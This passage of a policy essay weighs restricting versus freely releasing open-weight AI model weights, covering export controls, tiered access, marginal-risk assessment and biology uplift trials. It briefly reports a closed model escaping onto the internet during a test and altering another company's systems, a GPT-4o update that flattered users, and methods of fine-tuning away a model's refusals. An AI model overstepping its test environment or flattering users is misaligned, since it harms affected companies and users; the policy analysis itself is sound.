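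Other proposals are less technical. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggests certifying distributors, requiring approved shipping companies and replacing paper waybills, which are easy to forge, with digital ones. CNAS proposes requiring exporters and owners to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad. It also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, like the 10 to 30 percent of penalties that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays. Rewards seem particularly suited to a case like Supermicro's, in which the seller's own employees are accused and their colleagues might have noticed.

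### What would show whether the checks work

Random inspections would be more informative than counting prosecutions, which could rise because of more smuggling or better enforcement. If inspectors chose 500 servers at random from those exported to Southeast Asia and found 5 percent missing, they could be fairly confident that the true share was between about 3 and 7 percent. Comparing that share with the cases investigators already know about would also give an estimate to replace Epoch AI's guess that a quarter of smuggling comes to light.

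Gray-market prices are an easier indicator to track. William's customer paid $50,000 per H100, about double the manufacturer's price in one of the Singapore cases. If checks make smuggling harder, that markup should rise, unless demand in China falls. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures should also shrink, although it could shrink because smugglers moved to another country.

For rented chips, the most useful figure would be how much computing power each large provider supplies to companies with Chinese parents before and after February 17, 2027, the deadline for existing contracts. Auditors could then look for Chinese owners behind a sample of the remaining customers and see how many the provider had missed. Researchers could also repeat the shell-company experiment with cloud companies by posing as customers with suspicious ownership and asking to rent 1,000 chips.

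Light checks on small accounts need a different test. When the police trace an attack to a rented server, they could record whether the provider's files identified the person who rented it. If the name on file was usually stolen, the checks would be collecting documents from millions of honest customers with little benefit.

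## The case for limiting the release of model weights

Checks on chip customers cannot stop a small group from downloading a capable model and running it on one server. The last chance to stop that group is before the developer publishes the weights, so some people who worry about misuse want to limit publication.

Few advocates of limits want to prohibit open-weight models in general. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who has written several papers about the risks, says in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it is "really hard to overstate" how beneficial they are. Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). More commonly, advocates argue that developers should have to test their most capable models before publishing them, and should withhold the weights if the results are bad.

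### The argument step by step

The core argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.
2. People who download the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Some capabilities help attackers more than they help defenders.
4. Developers should therefore withhold a model's weights until testing shows that it lacks those capabilities.

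Few people dispute the first premise, that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released that August, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

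The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights is a reason to wait because people often discover what a model can do only after its release. Irreversibility alone would not be enough, since harmless acts such as publishing a cookbook are also irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that waits can still release the weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are released.

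An example with invented figures shows how much it can matter that published weights cannot be withdrawn. Suppose an open model would bring its users $100 million of benefits a month, so delaying its release by two months for testing costs $200 million. There is a 1 percent chance that the model has a dangerous capability, and testing would detect it 80 percent of the time. If the published copies would cause $50 billion of damage, testing saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 billion, or $400 million, twice the cost of waiting. If the developer could instead withdraw the model after $1 billion of damage, testing would save an average of only $8 million and would not justify the delay.

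This calculation should count only the extra damage from this particular release. If an equally capable model is already online, the figure may be close to zero, so the argument applies mainly to models at or near the frontier. But comparing each model only with the last one can understate the total risk, because small increases can add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent, even if each one looked acceptable at the time.

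Tests of an open-weight model have to account for users removing its safeguards. Users can fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals, and they can leave out the separate filters that check questions and answers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release.

A closed model can pass a safety test because it refuses dangerous requests and its developer watches for misuse. Attackers can remove the refusals from an open model, so it should pass only if it would be of little use to them afterward. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability may be acceptable on a company's own servers but too dangerous in published weights.

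### Which capabilities favor attackers

The third premise is the most disputed, and biology provides the strongest argument for it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The US first authorized a vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating the public took much longer. Vaccine researchers could use the same open model as the attacker, but they would still have to run trials and manufacture doses.

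Amodei presents this as a concern that still needs testing. He was responding to an open letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is "at least as likely".

In cybersecurity, the balance is less clear, because a defender can use an AI model to find a flaw and then send a fix to millions of computers within days. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives two reasons why attackers may still have the advantage. Defenders have to guard every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. Defenders also hesitate to put unreliable AI tools in charge of important systems, whereas an attacker can usually tolerate a few failed attempts. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward attackers having the short-term advantage, though a poll is weak evidence on this question.

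A more modest argument for limits is that delaying the release of weights gives defenders a head start against hackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute urges defenders with access to the best closed models to act before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. In its tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The institute put the overall gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

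The gap in general ability may be even shorter. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. Delaying its release by three months would have roughly doubled the time defenders had to prepare. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so delaying Kimi would have achieved less if Amazon or another developer had caught up in the meantime.

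### Anthropic's position

Amodei made his argument about biology in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic. Reports had suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. The headline of an Axios article that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, gave a similar impression. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

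His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear applies whether or not that government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and security services.

Amodei's second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models from any country may be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would not stop a terrorist group from downloading a Chinese model.

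That is a convincing reply to anyone who proposes such a ban to prevent attacks. Some officials had a different aim, however. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, they suggested restrictions as retaliation for distillation, in which Chinese developers allegedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Amodei wants to deal with distillation separately, as one of three measures he supports:

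- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.
- **Action against distillation.** The government should deter distillation on an industrial scale. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot take them past it.
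- **Mandatory testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Only the testing requirement would directly limit the publication of weights. The other measures would make Chinese models less capable, whether or not their developers published the weights. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks the party might agree, because biological weapons threaten China too.

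Anthropic sells access to closed models, so all three measures could hinder its competitors. Axios notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones, which critics call regulatory capture. This is a good reason to examine Amodei's arguments closely, but not all of his positions favor his company. The testing would also apply to Anthropic's models, and the ban he opposes would have removed some of its cheapest competitors from the American market.

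### Tiers between open and closed

Staged release goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in steps, starting with the smallest version. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an influential early case for intermediate options in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), where they looked for ways to get the benefits of open release without publishing the weights of the riskiest models.

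Özcan and colleagues describe four levels of access in *Beyond the Binary*. They would keep most systems openly downloadable, and they expect many existing models to count as low-risk and stay online.

The next level is for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific benefits. Only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, and they would have to protect them from theft. Özcan and colleagues compare this to UK Biobank, a medical database that scientists need approval to use. A single leak would defeat the restriction by letting anyone download the weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

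A "sandbox" avoids that danger because the weights never leave the host's servers. Researchers can use and experiment on the model there, so the host can let in more people for lower-risk work. They have less freedom than they would with their own copy. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work internally needs direct access to the weights, so the host would have to allow such experiments on its own machines.

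At the strictest level, the developer does not release the model. Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to some of the most capable models. They do not set the thresholds between levels, but want government AI safety institutes to develop them with outside experts. A model could later move to a more open level, for example if better ways of tracing copies made release safer.

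Tse and colleagues propose a similar system of green, yellow and red zones. A developer would publish a green-zone model in full, restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. One of the two organizations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Its commercial interests are very different from Anthropic's, yet it also supports testing before release and accepts that developers should hold some models back.

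Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a staged release can work for a company whose business depends on openness. But Z.AI decided when the model was ready, and the framework gives no outsider the power to overrule that decision.

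The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This keeps costs down for small developers, but as closed models improve, a model well below the best of them in 2028 could be more capable than anything available in 2026. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the threshold for this reason, and regulators would probably also need some limits that did not depend on the comparison with closed models.

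### How well developers test open models now

For now, each developer decides how much testing its models need. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety work. As part of this work, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, 2025). Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues.

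A review from the research organization RAND suggests that OpenAI's approach is unusual. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, fail to account for the particular risks of open ones. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

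Casper, who helped write the RAND paper, and other colleagues describe how to test an open model realistically. Evaluators should tamper with the model as an attacker would, for example by training it on harmful material, and then measure what it can do. A test that only asks the original model dangerous questions and counts its refusals would miss what the model can do after tampering.

RAND's result is about how developers test their models, so it does not mean that 36 of the 37 families are dangerous, and many may be harmless. But the result is good evidence against relying on voluntary testing. A developer that tests thoroughly spends money and time, while a competitor that skips the tests can publish first. A legal requirement would remove that advantage, at least among developers it could be enforced against.

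### What should happen when a model fails

MacCarthy argues that mandatory safety reviews would have no "teeth" unless the government could ban models that fail them. Otherwise, a developer could publish the weights even after a bad result. The power to ban matters more for open-weight models because their developers can't rely on adding filters or restricting access to approved customers, as developers of closed models can. They can only retrain a model that fails or withhold its weights.

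Amodei's statement calls for mandatory testing but doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy is more explicit, and also objects to the reported exemption for open-weight models in the voluntary US program. One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 would face.

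Critics often say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because bad actors will remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and close the customers' accounts. A better answer is to test what the model can do without its safeguards, as Casper and colleagues propose.

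### Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban

Opponents of mandatory testing can argue that it would effectively ban open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Most come from people who could not afford to hire teams of biologists and hackers to test their models. Even a rich developer might never be able to prove that nobody could misuse its model.

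Supporters answer the objection about the number of models by limiting the tests to the most capable ones, of which there are few. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for safety tests. The many modified versions of existing models are harder to deal with, because a small change can remove safeguards or add a dangerous skill. According to Tse and colleagues, the European Union treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's capabilities, generality or risk. Under a similar rule, a student who trained an existing model to write in Welsh would not need a new safety test.

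Supporters also point out that if a model failed a test, the developer could still offer it in a sandbox or through its own servers while working on a safer version. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI reports that this can be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

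The method seems best suited to biology, where Amodei's argument is also strongest. A developer could leave out much of the literature on dangerous viruses, and most customers would never notice. The method is harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can find and fix security flaws needs much of the same knowledge as one that exploits them. A strict cybersecurity test might therefore block the release of useful coding models, so the objection is stronger for those models.

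The standard of proof would mainly determine how restrictive the tests are. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, Anthropic similarly could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

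If regulators demanded proof of safety, no frontier model could pass, so the requirement would amount to a ban on publishing frontier weights. A workable rule would have to set a limited test, such as giving a skilled team a month and a fixed amount of computing power to try to make the model dangerous. The developer could publish the weights if the model gave the team little more help than existing sources do. Some dangerous models would probably pass, because attackers would have more than a month and might find better methods.

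## The case for free release of model weights

Supporters of open-weight models accept that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. They think the benefits of publication are usually worth that risk, and that anyone proposing a restriction should first show that open models add to the dangers people already face.

### The letter of July 24, 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. While officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defending open weights in general. Nvidia's copy lists the 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

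The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They expect open weights to widen access in a similar way, because a start-up or university can build on a published model without training its own. An organization can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. The letter does not mention China.

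Supporters of free release also argue that open weights give customers "sovereignty", meaning control over their own data and the models they have adapted. A company that spends a year improving a downloaded model keeps the result, even if it changes suppliers.

On security, the signatories say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models that they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face had just run such a model itself to investigate a break-in. The signatories add that closed models can also fail or be breached, perhaps without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

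The letter's signatories also defend distillation, which surprised Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model and build Kimi K3. The signatories call distillation common and legitimate, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. They do not explain how to distinguish legitimate distillation from unlawful copying, which is the main point in dispute.

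In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights expand access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. But he doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and would settle such questions by testing. The letter's signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and favor protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but do not say whether mandatory testing would be premature.

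### What the signatories sell

Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Amazon joined too, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by August 3. Anthropic did not sign, and neither did Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI, the Chinese developers with the most to lose from a ban.

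Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become its main customers. Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, would get cheaper models that it can customize.

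OpenAI's interest is less obvious, because free models compete with its own. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears the government will decide which models companies may offer. The company had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The letter's claims may still be true, but it offers little evidence for them, so they need to be checked against other sources.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

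A researcher who uses a closed model can usually only send it questions and read the answers. With the weights, the researcher can also trace the calculations inside the model, change some of them and see how the answers differ. Safety testers can attack the model with the same tools criminals would use.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes further benefits of open models for science. Companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier experiments. Built-in safeguards can also block legitimate work. One team simulating social media behavior needed a model that would produce toxic comments, which most closed models would have suppressed.

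However, researchers who have the weights but not the training data may be unable to tell whether a model solved a test or had already seen the answers. They also cannot easily trace a bias to its source.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker here than the letter implies. A programmer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can often point to the faulty lines and rewrite them. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do.

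Controlled access could preserve much of the research benefit, for example through the sandboxes Özcan and colleagues propose. But the host would decide who gets in and which experiments they may run. A developer might hesitate to admit its harshest critics, who, like anyone else, could examine a published model without asking.

### Private data and uninterrupted access

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to an AI company. Banks and law firms have similar reasons to keep data in-house, though criminals who run a model locally get the same privacy. A local model also works where the internet connection is poor.

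The privacy benefit is greatest for small models. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up 500 gigabytes. Four H200 chips can hold it, with little memory left for users' requests. A large hospital could buy a suitable server, but a small clinic would probably rent access from a hosting company and have to trust it with the clinic's data. Limits on only the most capable models would therefore preserve most of the privacy benefit.

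Customers of closed models can also lose access suddenly, as they did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and gave no specific details of the security concern.

A business that had downloaded an equivalent model could have carried on working. That is an advantage for a hospital or a foreign government that cannot rebuild its systems quickly. But officials could not have shut down the downloaded model if it had been dangerous. A business can reduce its dependence on one supplier by keeping a less capable open model as a backup, so it does not need every frontier model to be open.

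### Whether open weights disperse power

The developer of a closed model decides what the model will discuss and which uses are acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues argue that one company should not make these decisions alone for a technology that influences how people find information and communicate. With open weights, a community can adapt a model to its own language or set different rules for the model's behavior. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists decentralized power as a benefit of open models but warns that they allow misuse nobody can monitor.

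The letter presents this as a way to strengthen American leadership, but the same reasoning appeals to countries that do not want to depend on American companies. A week before the letter, Chinese President Xi Jinping said AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". An American ban on open weights could leave Chinese developers as the main suppliers to those countries.

Releasing a model's weights spreads control over its use more than control over its development. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million. By Heim and Egan's estimate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost nearly 60 times as much. Users still depend on the few companies willing to spend that much and give the model away, and those companies can stop doing so. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark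 1.1. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that open models will reduce concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies, several of which signed the letter.

The argument about single points of failure has a similar limit. Companies can customize an open model in different ways, so a fault in one version may not affect the others. But Tse and colleagues warn that if thousands of products use the same few base models, they can all inherit the same flaw.

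### How to measure the added risk

These benefits would not justify publishing a model that caused far more harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They call this the marginal risk and set out six steps for assessing it.

Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to assess a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell on using language models for spear-phishing. In spear-phishing, a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to its recipient, such as an email to an accountant that appears to come from their boss and asks for an urgent payment.

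| Step | What someone proposing a restriction has to establish | Hazell's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who sends the emails, and with what skills and money | Clear |
| Existing risk | How much these scams already cost without open models | Partial |
| Existing defenses | How many emails the filters in mail services and operating systems stop | Missing |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How many more scams succeed because of open models | Missing |
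| Ease of new defenses | Whether better filters could keep up | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the result | Missing |

Hazell's experiment showed that AI could write convincing scam emails cheaply. But it used OpenAI's closed models, so it could not show that open weights made the problem worse.

A hypothetical example shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose a gang uses an open model to send 100,000 tailored emails. Filters stop 95 percent of them, and 1 percent of the people who receive one send money, so the gang has 50 victims. If the gang could have sent the same emails undetected with a closed model, the open model added no victims. If the closed model's developer would have shut the gang's account after 10,000 emails, there would have been only five victims, so the open model added 45. The number of added victims depends almost entirely on how well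 closed developers detect misuse.

Outside researchers seldom have those figures, because mail services, banks and AI companies hold them. Anyone who wants a restriction will therefore find the framework hard to satisfy. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined were incomplete. They stress that these studies did not by themselves show that open models increase risk, though the studies were not necessarily wrong.

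The framework does not always favor open release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, but considered it substantial for fake sexual images of real people. Someone can adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop. Because such models had already spread, the paper recommends acting against the adapted versions and the websites that share the images, but it does not recommend limits on publishing weights.

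A new model's risk should be judged against what a criminal could otherwise have used. Comparing it with the top models instead can make it look safer than it is. A week after Kimi K3's release, a columnist for Semafor argued that the model posed little threat to national security because it was much worse than the top models at finding security flaws. But a criminal who would be caught using the top models might still gain a lot from a weaker one that nobody monitors.

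The framework has other limitations, some of which its authors acknowledge. It covers only dangers that people have already thought of, and it offers no method for weighing risks against benefits. Because small added risks can accumulate, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends deciding first how much total risk is tolerable and keeping that limit fixed.

### NTIA's decision to monitor

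The US government used the idea of marginal risk when it first examined open-weight models in detail. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI asked for a report on these models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments. NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), compares three policies.

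The government could restrict publication of the most capable models. NTIA thought this might keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states, but would hamper safety research and could push investment abroad. Restrictions would also do little if other countries kept publishing similar models, and some commenters argued that they would violate free-speech law. At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or subsidize open models. This would burden developers least, but officials would learn less about the dangers and have less time to prepare.

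In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open model weights or to rule them out permanently. It chose to monitor the risks and build the capacity to act on them. It warned that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering some of the missing evidence.

For each danger, NTIA wanted the government to track a set of indicators, choose a threshold for each and prepare possible responses. An example template for weapons uses two indicators, which are how much training someone would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how easily they could get the materials. Officials would consider restricting the model or the materials if a person with a master's degree could build the weapon with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, but would do nothing if it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials.

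The most general indicator was the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Officials could use closed models as an early warning instead of waiting for an open model to cause harm.

### Warning signs since 2024

NTIA left experts in each field to set the thresholds and offered its weapons template only as an example. Nobody can therefore say that a particular model has crossed an official threshold, but two of the indicators have clearly changed.

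The lag between closed and open-weight models has become shorter. Most estimates that NTIA collected in 2024 ranged from six months to a year and a half. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, and Raschka estimated 93 days. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found the gap narrowing. The estimates measure different abilities, so the trend is only approximate.

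NTIA's report took nine months from Biden's order to publication, and it only recommended a policy. If officials had begun similar work when a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model in 2026, an open model might have had the same ability before they finished. Monitoring can still work on this timescale, but only if the government has already decided how it will respond to a warning.

The second change is in the closed models that NTIA wanted to use as an early warning. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programs. Only four months later, an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. That does not show that GLM-5.2 was equally capable in biology, but under NTIA's approach, Anthropic's finding should have prompted officials to test the next open models for that ability.

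NTIA's recommendation is often cited as a reason not to restrict open weights, but its reasoning also depends on monitoring that the government has only partly carried out. The government may not have been able to do more. NTIA said in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many AI risks, and the voluntary testing program of 2026 reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies.

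### Why past releases are a weak guide to the next one

A finding that open models have not added much risk applies only to the models studied. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the added risk from hacking was low, but they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to AI tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Their paper appeared in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model.

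The absence of disasters so far also proves little. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet occurred, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. RAND reviewed 37 families of open-weight models. If each had an independent 8 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. The true risk was probably much lower, but the record alone cannot establish that. It is even weaker evidence about a future model with abilities that none of the 37 had.

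Supporters of open release can reply that the same reasoning would justify delaying almost any new technology, because someone can always imagine that the next version will be different, and that a delay also means losing research and products. The early-warning approach is their best answer, because it lets the government leave most models alone and act when tests of a closed model reveal a specific danger. But then somebody has to test open models for that danger before their developers publish them, which is close to what Amodei proposes.

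The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. If the risk is phishing, publishing the weights seems a reasonable default, since mail services can improve their filters after a mistake and the damage comes in many small losses. If the model might help someone start a pandemic, waiting makes more sense, because one mistake could kill millions of people before anyone could correct it.

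## How much open weights add to misuse

The two camps would disagree much less if they knew how much an open-weight model adds to what an attacker can already do. The evidence varies by type of harm. In biology, researchers have run experiments but have no known attacks to study. In hacking, government institutes have measured what the models can do, and there are records of a few real incidents. For sexual images of children and of adults who never consented, the evidence comes mostly from police and charities and shows harm that has already happened.

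### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The best test of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random and could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

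Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). However, the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

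So few people finished that the trial could not settle the question. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They also supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial does not show whether a beginner could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

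Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Heavy AI users did no better than light users at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to make the comparison. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, though newer models may not have this weakness.

AI made a much bigger difference in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, the assignment was only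 partly random, and a few people found some of the questions online.

The two results are compatible because the computer study required only correct answers, while people in the laboratory study also had to keep cells alive. Supporters of limits can point out that AI removed much of the knowledge barrier, and opponents can reply that the practical barrier mostly remained.

Neither study compared open models with closed ones. But the models in the laboratory trial ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous questions, so participants had roughly what an attacker would get from an equally capable open model. Open models that capable have since appeared. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the open-weight GLM-5.2 from June 2026 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a model newer than any in the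 trial.

In the computer study, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models answer such questions anyway, an open model adds little to misuse.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss addresses the question about open weights more directly, because it measured what the model could do after being deliberately altered. OpenAI imagined a technically skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left the model as capable as before. They then trained it further in biology and hacking.

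The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Its hacking scores barely changed, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that the altered model stayed below the company's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

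OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, gpt-oss was clearly better than all three, even before the harmful training. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

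OpenAI gave gpt-oss harmful training but compared it with three rival models more or less as released. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have seemed to add even less. This makes OpenAI's conclusion about its own model more believable.

But the test did not show how dangerous the open models had become as a group. The finding that gpt-oss adds little risk beyond DeepSeek's model is reassuring only if DeepSeek's model is fairly safe. OpenAI did not measure the worst that DeepSeek's model could do, and it warns that small added risks can accumulate from one release to the next.

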